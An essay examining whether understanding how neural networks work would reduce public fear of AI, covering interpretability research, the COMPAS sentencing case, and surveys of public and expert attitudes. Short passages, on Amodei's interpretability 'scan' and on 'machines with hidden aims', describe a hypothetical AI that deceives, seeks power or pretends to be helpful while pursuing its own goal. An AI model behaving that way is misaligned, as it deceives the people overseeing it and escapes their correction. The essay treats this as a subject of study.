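# Would understanding how AI thinks make people less afraid of it? The black-box problem and public anxiety

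## What does it mean to call an AI system a black box?

A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs people can see, but they do not understand how it turns one into the other. In artificial intelligence, the phrase mostly refers to neural networks, which are used in chatbots, image recognition and much automated decision-making. The people who build these programs can inspect every number inside them but still cannot fully explain why they behave as they do. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the companies that make such systems, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that outsiders are often "surprised and alarmed" to learn this, and that they are right to be concerned.

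If people are alarmed by AI because it is a black box, they might be less afraid if somebody could work out what happens inside it. Whether that is plausible depends on what makes the system opaque, and to whom, because the term "black box" covers several different situations.

### How a network gets its rules

It helps to start with a program that is not a black box. Suppose a bank scores loan applicants with this formula and lends to anyone who reaches 5 points:

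score = 2 × (years in current job) + 1 × (income in tens of thousands) − 3 × (missed payments)

The numbers 2, 1 and −3 are the formula's weights. An applicant with four years in the job, an income of 30,000 and three missed payments scores 8 + 3 − 9 = 2, and the bank refuses the loan. Anyone can see why from the formula. Each missed payment takes three points off any applicant's score, so with one fewer this applicant would have scored exactly 5. The reason is just as easy to see whether a banker chose the weights or a computer fitted them to old loan records.

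The bank could instead give the same three facts to a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, one per connection, adds up the results and passes on the total, usually after a small extra step such as replacing a negative total with zero. The numbers the units compute for a given input are called the network's activations. If the network has three layers of 1,000 units between the applicant's details and the final score, it has 3,000 weights leading into the first layer, a million between each layer and the next, and 1,000 leading to the output. The total is 2,004,000 weights, compared with three before.

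The difficulty comes from the simple step that turns negative totals into zero. Without it, the layers would combine into a single linear formula, and the two million weights would reduce back to three. With it, a given unit is active for some applicants and inactive for others. Which units are active depends on the applicant's job and income, so a missed payment no longer has one fixed effect. Beyond the first layer, the weights also don't correspond to anything a banker would recognise.

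Nobody writes those two million numbers. They start out random. A training procedure runs past applicants through the network, measures how far its answers fall from the right ones, works out for each weight whether a slight increase or decrease would have reduced the error, and shifts the weight a little in that direction:

new weight = old weight − (step size) × (change in error per unit change in the weight)

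Training then repeats this a very large number of times. Language models learn in the same way, but their task is to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. The error for each token is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A probability of one half gives an error of 0.69 and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6, so training adjusts the weights to make real text more probable. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) says that the company's engineers design the rules of training but not the behaviours that result.

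A trained network can learn something quite different from what its programmer had in mind. Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?* (2016) recounts an early case. In 1991 Dean Pomerleau, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, trained a network to steer a Humvee by having it imitate his own driving for a few minutes at a time. It worked until the vehicle came to a bridge and swerved. Pomerleau discovered that the network had been using the grass at the roadside to find the direction of the road, though no line of code mentioned grass, and the bridge had none. He found this out by testing the network on many different images and watching its outputs, not by reading its weights.

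That method is limited by the number of possible inputs. The bank could run its network on all 11,193 combinations of 0 to 40 years in a job, an income of 0 to 200,000 in steps of 10,000, and 0 to 12 missed payments. The resulting table would be a complete record of what the network does, though not of how it does it. But a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can receive about 10^470 different prompts of just 100 tokens each. Nobody can test them all, so anyone who wants to know how the model will behave on untried prompts needs some understanding of how it works inside.

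### Secret, unread or too complex

Jenna Burrell's 2016 paper *How the Machine 'Thinks'* distinguishes three reasons why a program's workings may be hidden. A company or government may keep the program secret. The program may be open, but written in code and statistics that most people aren't trained to read. Or the learned model may be so complex that even an expert with full access cannot connect its millions of weights to the kinds of reasons humans give.

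The distinction matters because the remedies have little in common. A court can order a company to disclose a secret formula, and a teacher can show people how to read one, but neither does much about complexity. Some companies publish the weights of their language models, but anyone who downloads those billions of numbers will understand the model roughly as little as the company does. *On the opacity of deep neural networks*, an article in the *Canadian Journal of Philosophy*, distinguishes between not knowing why a trained network gives a certain output and not knowing why training produced that network. The article also allows that in one sense such networks are not opaque at all. This seems right, since anyone with the weights can redo every multiplication by hand, but a list of two million multiplications is not the explanation a loan applicant wants when they ask why the bank refused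 them.

### The sentencing of Eric Loomis

People easily confuse the reasons for calling a system a black box, as the best-known legal case about algorithmic opacity shows. Prosecutors in La Crosse County, Wisconsin, accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee an officer and driving a vehicle without the owner's consent. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates from one to ten how likely people with a similar history are to reoffend. Loomis scored high on all three risk scales. The judge cited the scores among the reasons for refusing probation and sentenced him to a total of six years of confinement and five of supervision.

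Loomis appealed, arguing that there was no way to check the score's accuracy because Northpointe, the developer of COMPAS, kept its weighting of the factors a trade secret. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin rejected the appeal in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). It reasoned that Loomis had seen the scores and could verify the 21 questions and answers about criminal history that came with them. The trial judge had also said that the sentence would have been exactly the same without COMPAS. But the court required future sentencing reports to include a warning that the weighting is secret, and it barred judges from treating the score as the deciding factor. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the outcome but wrote separately that the court's own "lack of understanding of COMPAS" had been a significant problem. The judges had repeatedly asked the lawyers on both sides how the tool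 worked and got few answers, but they had also turned down Northpointe's request to file a brief about it.

All this reads like a court facing a machine too intricate for lawyers. As far as anyone can tell from the documentation, it was nothing of the kind. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, reproduce Northpointe's published formula for the violence score. With the notation slightly tidied, it is:

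score = −*w*₁ × age − *w*₂ × age at first arrest + *w*₃ × history of violence + *w*₄ × vocation and education + *w*₅ × history of noncompliance

This is like the bank's loan formula, but it has five weights instead of three, and their values are missing. Three of the terms are small scores that Northpointe compiles from a long questionnaire, so the arithmetic is tedious, but a lawyer who had the missing values could do it on paper. Human experts designed the tool from surveys, without any standard learning algorithm. Rudin and colleagues remark that COMPAS has been so prominent in arguments about machine learning that people easily forget it isn't machine learning.

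Secrecy causes its own problems. When Rudin and colleagues tried to reconstruct Northpointe's general risk score from the records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, the scores did not fit the documented linear formula, under which the score should fall by the same amount with each year of age. Their estimate of the age component fell by 0.056 points a year up to about 33, by 0.032 a year from there to 50, and by 0.021 after that. The reconstruction depends on assumptions that no outsider can confirm. Northpointe could settle the matter by publishing the formula with its numbers filled in, but the makers of a large neural network have no such document to publish.

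### Readable models and explained ones

Interpretability is the extent to which people can understand how a model produces its outputs, and the word also names the research that tries to improve this. One approach is to build a model that people can read from the start. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, propose a test for such models. The readable parts must be part of the computation, so that changing them changes the output. The loan formula passes this test because changing −3 to −1 changes who gets a loan.

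The usual alternative is a post-hoc explanation, which a separate tool or the model itself produces after a decision has been made. This explanation may not match what the model computed. A typical tool makes many small changes to the input, measures how the output changes, and estimates which parts of the input mattered.

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that post-hoc explanation is a mistake wherever the stakes are high. Rudin reasons that an explanation that matched the model everywhere could replace it, so a simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere, and the reader does not know where. An explanation can also match the model's outputs while relying on different factors. The news organisation ProPublica analysed COMPAS scores with a linear model that included race, and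 concluded that the tool was biased against black defendants. Rudin replies that race correlates with age and criminal history in these data, so an approximation may use race even if the original does not.

The logical point seems to prove a little less than Rudin wants. "One fewer missed payment and you would have had the loan" reproduces almost nothing of the bank's formula, yet it is true, and it may be enough for that applicant. An explanation can leave out most of a model and still be true of a single case. But that doesn't guarantee it will hold for the next case, which is mostly what a court or a hospital needs to know.

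Rudin also argues that accuracy often does not require a black box, although people tolerate black boxes because they assume it does. From the Broward County data, a learning algorithm produced a model with three rules. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. This model is about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Rudin therefore suggests a law against deploying black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well.

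Rudin's claim about accuracy is mainly about data such as age and number of arrests, which already mean something before a model processes them. A language model, by contrast, receives a sentence as a string of tokens and has to learn during training how to pick out its grammar, topic or tone. Nobody has built a language model that people can read all the way through and that performs as well as today's best chatbots.

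Perhaps nobody can fully explain what a language model does. In *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, Cheng (2026) argues by contradiction that human-readable rules cannot capture everything such a model does. If they could, they would amount to an expert system, a program built from explicit if-then rules, and expert systems have always been weaker than language models. But that record covers only the rule sets people have managed to write. It doesn't show that a machine couldn't extract a much larger set from a trained model. Such a set might be too long for anyone to read, in which case Cheng would be right in practice, though not for the reason given.

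Researchers have made some progress in building readable language models, but only small ones. OpenAI trained small models with the vast majority of their weights forced to zero, so each unit has only a few connections to trace. In one of these models, researchers isolated the handful of connections that determine whether it closes a quotation in computer code with a single or a double mark. The technical paper, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), reports that this sparseness makes the models less capable. It also reports that keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains a challenge, and leading language models have many billions.

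*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger model, Steerling-8B, with 8 billion parameters (essentially weights). Its final stage builds each prediction partly from a library of more than 33,000 concepts that people can recognise, so a user can see which concepts contributed and strengthen or weaken them. The model comes within about 10% of the average test scores of similar-sized models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training. In smaller trial models, the penalty for readability stayed roughly fixed as size increased, which counts against the common belief that it must grow.

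However, the concept stage holds only 4% of the parameters and sits on top of a transformer, the standard type of network for language. A reader can see that a concept fed into the answer, but to learn how the layers underneath arrived at that concept, researchers still need the same after-the-fact methods they apply to any other network. So the reply to Rudin holds for now, though it is weaker than it was a few years ago.

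### Whose understanding?

"Understanding" needs the same care as "black box", because the word applies to at least three different achievements by different people.

Researchers understand a mechanism when they can say which parts of a model compute what and can confirm this by altering those parts. The quotation-mark circuit meets that standard. It still performed its task when OpenAI's researchers removed the rest of the model, and the model failed at the task when they deleted the circuit's few connections instead. Researchers who read the activations of ordinary, tangled networks aim for the same standard but mostly meet it only for parts of a network.

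A user wants to understand a single decision, such as why a bank refused them a loan and what would have to change for it to approve one. Someone who learns that they would have got the loan with 1,000 dollars less debt can act on that without knowing what a model's weights are. Loomis wanted a similar explanation. He had the questions, his answers and a bar chart, but he didn't know how his answers had produced the chart.

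Most people have no particular decision in mind when they worry about AI. They may have or lack a sense of understanding, which is how well they feel they understand something, whether or not they do. Researchers can test an account of a mechanism with an experiment. They can also test how well a user understands a decision by asking the user to predict what the system would do if the facts were different. But they can measure a sense of understanding only by asking people to report it, and a vivid comparison might raise it without adding any knowledge.

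It is possible to have one of these without the others. Northpointe's staff presumably knew their formula, but that did not help the defendant. People also get by without understanding the mechanism of things they are used to. Pierre Baldi, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Irvine, told Scientific American that people trust their own brains all the time with no idea how they work.

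### The hope, written out

The idea that understanding AI would make people less afraid of it sounds like one claim. Written out, it is a chain of at least five:

1. People fear AI in large part because neither they nor its makers understand how it works.
2. Researchers can come to understand it, either by learning to read what happens inside existing models or by building machines that think more like humans and are easier to follow for that reason.
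3. Researchers can turn what they learn into explanations that match what the model computed and that a person without training can follow.
4. People who receive such explanations will feel that they understand.
5. People who feel that they understand will be less afraid.

The argument that understanding AI would make people less afraid depends on each of three steps. Researchers must learn how a system works, that knowledge must help users understand particular decisions, and that understanding must reduce public fear. If people fear AI mainly because of what it may do to their jobs, for instance, even a perfect explanation of how it works would not reduce that fear.

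Amodei wants interpretability to make AI less dangerous by working like a medical scan, which would find a tendency to deceive or seek power in a model so that its makers could correct it before release. This requires researchers to understand the mechanism and companies to act on what they find, but it doesn't require anyone outside the laboratory to follow an explanation or feel better. AI could therefore become safer while the public stayed as frightened as before. People could also be calmed by a reassuring explanation of a system that was no safer.

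## What do people fear about AI?

Whether understanding AI would calm the public depends on what alarms people now. Polls show how many people are worried and which worries they name when asked, but they are much worse at showing why people became worried.

### How many people are worried

Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has put the same question to US adults every year since 2021: does the increased use of AI in daily life make them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both? McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, give the percentages who answered "more concerned than excited":

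| Year | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| 2022 | 38 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| 2023 | 52 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| 2024 | 51 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| 2025 | 50 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| 2026 | 52 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

Pew surveyed 3,488 members of its American Trends Panel, a standing group of respondents, between 22 and 28 June 2026. The results represent the whole adult population, with a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points (Pew Research Center, 2026). The rise from 50% to 52% in the past year may therefore be chance, but the rise from 37% over five years is far too large for that. The share who were more excited than concerned halved over the same five years, from 18% to 9%.

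Almost the whole rise came between 2022 and 2023. A yearly international survey by the polling company Ipsos shows a sudden shift at the same time, which *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) connects with the introduction of ChatGPT. Since then the American total has barely moved, but concern among people aged 50 to 64 fell from 59% to 47%, while among adults under 30 it rose from 42% to 55%, the first majority in that age group. The age groups don't contain the same people each year, since someone who was 29 in 2021 is now in the next group up.

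Americans are more worried about AI than people in most other countries surveyed. *Concern and excitement about AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports answers to the same question from 25 countries. A median of 34% of adults were more concerned than excited, 42% were equally concerned and excited, and 16% were more excited. About half of adults were mainly concerned in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece. Excitement was not the most common answer in any country.

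These numbers depend a lot on how the question is worded. Ipsos asks separately whether products and services that use AI make people nervous and whether they make people excited. In its 2026 survey of 32 countries, an average of 50% said they were nervous, and Ipsos' *The British reserve* puts the British figure at 62%, with 29% excited. Yet when Pew asked its question in Britain, only 47% of women and 32% of men were more concerned than excited. Ipsos finds that many people are both nervous and excited, and they can answer "equally" to Pew's question.

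Neither figure measures how frightened people are. Someone who thinks AI will damage elections and supports a law against it is concerned, whether or not they lose sleep over it. Pew asks how AI makes people feel, but the answers show only whether worry or excitement is stronger, so someone with a mild worry and no excitement gives the same answer as someone in real distress.

Psychologists distinguish seeing a threat from fearing it. *The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)* (2020), which introduces a questionnaire specifically about AI, treats seeing a threat as necessary for fear but not sufficient. It also found that people's perceptions of threat affected the fear they reported. So a rise in concern like the one Pew found makes a rise in anxiety more likely but doesn't establish it. In *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, a review of 251 studies, however, Biały, Elliot and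 Meckin (2025) complain that researchers often use "perception", "attitude", "acceptance" and "trust" interchangeably.

AI is also only one of many things people worry about. In *AI becomes a top global concern*, Zhang and Johnson describe a poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries by the research firm Public First. Just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years. That put it ahead of immigration, but most respondents chose other concerns.

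### What they are worried about

Job loss comes up in nearly every survey. McClain and Park report that 71% of US adults expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Among adults under 30, the share rose from 61% to 73%.

It is less clear whether people fear for their own jobs or for the economy as a whole. In two surveys of about 1,300 US adults each, Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 58% expected a negative effect on employment, but only 29% were worried about losing their own job or having their hours cut. Another 30% were not working, so about 41% of those with jobs were worried. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) describes a similar mixture in Chapman University's latest yearly survey of American fears. AI harming the political process ranked third among all fears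 and AI hurting the economy ranked seventh, while AI replacing humans at work ranked lower but still in the top 25.

The Annenberg surveys covered 13 areas of life. Besides employment, people had the worst expectations for personal privacy (69% expected a negative effect), children's safety online (61%) and the accuracy of online news (51%). Medical research was the main exception, with 57% expecting a positive effect and 16% a negative one. Yet the neural networks that medical researchers use are black boxes too. If people feared AI mainly because nobody can see how it works, they would probably be uneasy about medical research as well, unless the benefits they expect there outweigh that concern.

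All these surveys gave people a list of fears, and people readily agree to fears they would never have thought of themselves. For example, The Daily Star's *US adults fear AI could steal jobs, Reuters poll shows* reports that in a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,446 US adults, 77% feared that someone could use AI to cause political chaos, 71% that it could permanently destroy too many jobs, and about two thirds that people might replace human relationships with AI companions.

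Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues (2025), in *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes*, let people use their own words. They recruited 330 US adults who matched the population in age, sex, ethnicity and political leaning. Participants rated their fear of AI from 0 ("no fear") to 10 ("terrified"), rated their hope in the same way, and wrote down what they feared and hoped for. The researchers used software to group sentences with nearly the same meaning, checked the groups by hand and kept one sentence from each. That left 86 distinct fears and 75 distinct hopes. They then sorted the fears into themes and counted how often each came up:

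| Theme | Mentions |
|---|---|
| Fewer jobs | 144 |
| Irresponsible use by countries or businesses | 66 |
| Misinformation | 55 |
| Humans losing control of AI | 49 |
| People becoming less creative | 42 |
| Lack of transparency about how AI decides | 27 |
| Bias | 26 |
| Over-reliance on AI | 20 |
| Conscious AI | 19 |
| Loss of privacy | 17 |
| More global conflict | 17 |
| Less social contact | 11 |

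Lack of transparency, the theme closest to the black-box problem, accounts for 27 of the 493 mentions, or about 5.5%. People mentioned jobs more than five times as often.

The counts also don't fit well with the paper's abstract, which singles out loss of control as what the public fears. That claim may come from a different part of the study, in which participants saw pairs of statements from interviews with prominent people in AI and picked the one they would rather see money spent on. Not letting AI operate without human oversight came third out of 40, and preventing AI from destroying humanity came sixth. Many people seem to share the fear of losing control once someone else brings it up, but fewer seem to think of it themselves. The participants were also not especially fearful, as their hope exceeded their fear by 0.8 points on average.

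Chapman University's *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 11* (2025) comes closest to asking people directly about not understanding AI. In it, 25.9% of Americans said they were afraid or very afraid of "Technology That I Don't Understand". That fear ranked 57th of 67, well below sharks (35.2%). In the same survey, 49.2% were afraid of AI replacing people in the workforce.

This item has two weaknesses as a test. It covers technology in general, so some respondents may have been thinking of something other than AI, such as their television. It also covers only the respondent's own lack of understanding. Most people don't understand how aeroplanes fly but are content that engineers do, and only 17.7% in the Chapman survey feared flying. Engineers don't fully understand AI, which a person could find much more disturbing than their own ignorance, but the Chapman item would not pick up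 that fear.

### Dread and the unknown

People may also misjudge where their fears come from. Someone could sincerely say they fear job losses from AI, and still find that prospect more frightening because AI seems impossible to understand. Research on risk avoids this problem by inferring what makes a hazard frightening without asking people to explain their fear.

The psychologist Paul Slovic summarised this work in *Perception of Risk*, an article in *Science* in 1987. Slovic and colleagues had asked people to rate dozens of hazards, such as bicycles, pesticides and nuclear power, on a series of characteristics: how new the hazard is, whether people can control their exposure, whether it could kill many at once, and so on. Many of these ratings rose and fell together. With factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few underlying scales behind many correlated ones, the researchers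 could account for most of the pattern with two. Roughly:

rating of a hazard on a characteristic ≈ *a* × (its dread) + *b* × (its unknownness)

The values of *a* and *b* depend on the characteristic. For "could kill many at once", *a* is large and *b* is small, while for "new", *a* is small and *b* is large. Dread covers hazards that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic, deadly and unfair in whom they harm. The unknown covers hazards that are invisible, new, slow to show their effects, and poorly understood by the people exposed to them or by science. Nuclear war scored very high on dread but not on the unknown, microwave ovens at the time showed the opposite pattern, and nuclear reactors scored high on both.

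How risky the public thought a hazard was, and how strictly they wanted the government to regulate it, depended mainly on dread and much less on the unknown.

Interpretability could most plausibly affect people's fear of the unknown, and only part of it. Understanding neural networks better will not make AI less new or make its long-term effects appear sooner. Nieman Reports' *Understanding Factors of Risk Perception*, a guide for journalists, also separates two causes of fear that could both be called "poorly understood". A risk may be hard for ordinary people to understand, or science may not have enough answers about it yet. Laboratory research gives scientists more answers, but it does not necessarily make a risk easier for the public to understand. The guide's example of a risk that is hard to understand is nuclear power, which physicists have understood very well for decades without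 the public being put at ease.

Dread includes the sense that nobody is in control. If researchers could find and remove a dangerous tendency in a model, as Amodei hopes, AI would be more controllable, and people who heard about this and believed it might also dread AI less. They would have to trust the researchers, though, because most of them could not check.

Slovic's results are also limited because they compare hazards with one another. They show that people fear nuclear war more than microwave ovens, but not how a lesson on microwaves would change a person's feelings about ovens. Only an experiment that gives an explanation to some people and withholds it from others can show that.

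Researchers have since applied this kind of rating study to AI in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) and *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024), which both focus mainly on how people weigh risks against benefits. *Perception Gaps* notes that earlier studies of other technologies repeatedly found that people tend to regard what they find useful as safe, and what they find risky as less useful. That pattern would fit the Annenberg result on medical research. It also suggests that a cure for a disease might improve AI's reputation more than any explanation of how the network found it.

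### Which fears depend on the black box?

If researchers could read any AI system as easily as the bank's loan formula, some fears about AI would make just as much sense as before, and others would not. The table sorts six of the main fears on that basis. The sorting is a matter of judgement, and the counts from Moreira and colleagues fit it only approximately.

| Fear | Mentions | Part that opacity plays |
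|---|---|---|
| Job loss | 144 | Little |
| Misuse, including misinformation | 121 | Little |
| Surveillance and loss of privacy | 17 | Little |
| Errors and bias | 26 (bias only) | Worsens it |
| Loss of human control | 49 | Worsens it |
| Machines with hidden aims | No separate count | Causes it |

**Job loss.** An employer replaces a worker with a machine because the machine is cheaper or better, and understanding how it works wouldn't change that. One of Moreira's participants mentioned that companies save on health insurance and time off. Interpretability could even make this fear more reasonable. Some hospitals, banks and courts presumably hold back from using AI because they can't check its reasoning, and a system they could check could take over more of their work.

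Participants also feared misuse, and wrote about fake videos of public figures and criminals who imitate a relative's voice. Tracing how the network produced the voice would not reduce the money a victim loses to such a scam. Interpretability might help a company find and remove dangerous abilities in a model before release, but people fear misuse because of other people's intentions.

**Surveillance.** In the 2025 Chapman survey, 52.7% of Americans were afraid of the government tracking their personal data, and 50.7% feared the same from corporations. The secrecy comes mostly from the organisations that do the tracking, so the remedy is disclosure or legal limits. If operators understood a tracking system perfectly, it would probably be more intrusive. The black-box problem matters a little when a model draws conclusions about people that even its operators did not expect.

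Together these three fears account for 282 of the 493 mentions, or 57%. The number of mentions doesn't measure how strongly people felt, so a fear that few people mentioned could still be the one that troubles them most.

**Errors.** Simple systems make mistakes too. The bank's formula would refuse some people who would have repaid, and anyone could see it doing so. Opacity makes it harder to find out when a system is wrong, why, and whether it will happen again. Until Pomerleau worked out why the Humvee had swerved at the bridge, nobody could have said which other roads were unsafe. A healthcare worker in Moreira's study feared that AI would misdiagnose patients and that staff would be liable for its mistakes. Being responsible for a diagnosis is worse when there is no way to check how the machine reached it. A good explanation would address this fear, provided that it matched what the model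 computed.

**Loss of human control.** People fear handing decisions to a machine because a competitor or an enemy has done so, and then finding that they cannot take them back. This could happen even if they understood the machine perfectly well. But a machine is harder to control if nobody can predict its behaviour, so opacity makes the fear harder to relieve, even though it doesn't create it.

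**Machines with hidden aims.** People may worry that an AI system is only pretending to be helpful while it pursues its own goal. An aim can stay hidden only in a system that people cannot read, so this fear depends on opacity more directly than any of the others. It is hard to say how common the fear is. Moreira and colleagues have no theme for it, and the nearest ones, humans losing control of AI and conscious AI, are different. Biały and colleagues note that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people across most kinds of thinking, is almost absent from empirical studies of public attitudes. Interpretability would not necessarily ease even this fear. If researchers could read a model reliably, finding no hidden aim would remove the reason for the fear, but finding one would give people a better reason to be afraid than they have now.

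## Are people who know more about AI less afraid of it?

People who score higher on tests of AI knowledge are slightly less afraid of AI, but they are usually also less willing to use it. If fear of AI came mainly from ignorance, the difference in fear would be much larger.

Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, compared people's AI literacy with their receptivity to AI across seven studies. They measured literacy by testing people's knowledge of AI rather than asking them to rate it themselves. Receptivity meant willingness to use AI or to have it used. Of 301 people the researchers asked online, 64% predicted that those who know more about AI would want to use it more. All 36 executives they asked at a large European insurance company said they would aim new AI products at customers with higher literacy.

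### Less afraid, but less willing

The figures on fear come from the fifth study, in which 1,000 people recruited online took a 17-question multiple-choice test and scored 12.55 on average. They also rated, from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("very much"), how much they feared that AI would make us lose our humanity, turn against humans, make humans obsolete, and leave people unable to connect with each other. Each person's fear score was the average of these four ratings.

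Each extra correct answer went with 0.09 points less fear. Chance alone would very rarely produce such a result in a sample this size, but the slope is shallow. Someone with 15 correct answers would on average score only 0.45 points lower on the seven-point scale than someone with 10. The test statistic that Tully and colleagues report (*t* = −3.56, with 998 degrees of freedom) also shows how much of the variation in fear goes with literacy:

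share of variation = *t*² ÷ (*t*² + degrees of freedom) = 12.67 ÷ 1,010.67 ≈ 0.013

So literacy accounts for just over 1% of the differences in fear between these people. A short quiz measures knowledge only roughly, which makes the link look weaker than it is. But if ignorance were the main source of fear, only a very inaccurate quiz would show a link this weak.

The same people rated four general statements about AI products, such as that they have more benefits than drawbacks. Receptivity, as measured by these ratings, was 0.04 points lower for each correct answer. People with higher literacy were less afraid of AI and rated it as more capable, but were still less receptive to it. This combination would be hard to explain if fear were the main thing that puts people off AI.

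Tully and colleagues think the explanation is magic. People who don't know how a program can write a love poem may assume that it needs something like human feeling to do so, and find it awe-inspiring. People who know about training data and pattern matching are less impressed. To test this, the researchers asked participants how far they agreed with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry", and whether thinking about AI gave them goosebumps. They then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a link between two things runs through a third. The strength of a path is the product of its steps:

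link through magic = (literacy's effect on seeing magic) × (magic's effect on awe) × (awe's effect on receptivity)

The first number is negative and the other two are positive, so the product is negative. The researchers estimated it at between −0.05 and −0.02, enough to account for at least half of the total link of −0.04. Fear works in the opposite direction, since people with higher literacy were less afraid of AI and so had one less reason to avoid it. When the researchers held fear and perceived capability constant, the negative link between literacy and receptivity became stronger.

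Mediation analysis assumes that the causes run in the order the researchers chose, and they measured everything in one sitting, so their data can't confirm that order. Seeing AI as magical also explained less in their fourth study, of 1,006 people who matched the US population on age, gender, ethnicity and region. Each correct answer on a 25-question test went with a 0.10-point lower preference for having AI rather than a human do a task, and seeing AI as magical accounted for only 0.01 to 0.03 points of that difference.

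The seventh study is more convincing because the researchers varied the type of task. They showed one group ten tasks that seem to need distinctly human qualities, such as writing an opinionated editorial, and another group ten tasks from the same fields that don't, such as checking an article's facts. All 1,006 participants rated whether they would prefer a human or an AI to do each task, again on a seven-point scale. For the tasks that seem to need human qualities, each correct answer on the literacy test went with a 0.12-point lower preference for AI. For the other tasks, each correct answer went with a 0.08-point higher preference. The magic explanation predicts this reversal because tasks like fact-checking don't inspire awe that knowledge could remove, so better-informed people can act on their higher opinion of what AI can do.

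When the researchers gave a separate group of 401 people a general knowledge test as well, literacy still predicted how often they had used AI tools in the past six months, with general knowledge, gender and readiness to adopt technology held constant. This suggests that the link between literacy and AI use isn't only due to low scorers needing more help. That need could explain the result of the second study, in which undergraduates with lower literacy were more willing to have a chatbot write their assignments, because weaker students might want that anyway.

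The first study, which covered 27 countries, is the weakest. It compared Tortoise Media's 2021 index of AI talent with an Ipsos poll about AI products from the same year. In a country with twice the talent score, agreement with the poll's favourable statements was about 6 percentage points lower, or just under 4 after the researchers adjusted for life expectancy, schooling and income. But the index counts AI job titles, programming activity, coursework and the like, so it mainly measures how many specialists a country has. The people Ipsos polled may have known no more about AI than anyone else. Also, one of the "favourable" statements was that AI would profoundly change the respondent's daily life, and someone who dreaded that change could agree with it too.

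### Experts and the public

The gap between specialists and everyone else is much wider than the one between high and low scorers on a quiz. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 5,410 US adults and 1,013 experts for Pew in the second half of 2024. The experts lived in the United States and had written or presented work at one of 21 AI conferences. The table gives the percentage of each group who held each view:

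| View | Experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47 | 11 |
| More concerned than excited | 15 | 51 |
| AI will benefit me personally | 76 | 24 |
| AI will mean fewer jobs over 20 years | 39 | 64 |
| Highly concerned about job loss | 25 | 56 |
| Highly concerned about less connection between people | 37 | 57 |
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information from AI | 70 | 66 |
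| Highly concerned about biased decisions | 55 | 55 |

The first two rows are weaker evidence that knowledge calms people than they seem, because experts differ from the public in more than knowledge. Experts have chosen to work on AI, many make their living from it, and three quarters expect to gain from it personally.

Differences among the experts also suggest that attitudes to AI depend on more than knowledge. Among the men, 53% were more excited than concerned, compared with 30% of the women, and it seems unlikely that the women knew that much less about AI. Among experts at universities, 60% had little or no confidence that US companies would develop AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies.

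AI experts were about as worried as the public about inaccurate information and bias, which they presumably understand better than most people. They were also nearly twice as likely to expect fewer jobs for truck drivers (62% against 33%). Understanding AI as well as the experts do might reduce some of the public's fears, but apparently not its fears about these issues.

Many AI researchers also think AI could go catastrophically wrong. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals or conferences (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). One question was about the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, so a minority must have given much higher numbers. According to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete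 by AI?* (2025), between 37.8% and 51.4% of the researchers, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to the way the survey framed these questions. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, from the organisation behind the survey, replies that the survey used four wordings, three of which produced a median of 5% and the other 10%. The result therefore doesn't depend on one phrase. However, all four asked about extinction or something like it, so they can't show whether raising the subject makes people rate it as more likely.

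More recent surveys also show concern among experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 in which experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good prediction records) thought a major, deadly event driven by AI was more likely than not by 2050. The Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future* lists experts' top concerns, including labour market disruption, damage to democracy and AI companies' power over their regulators.

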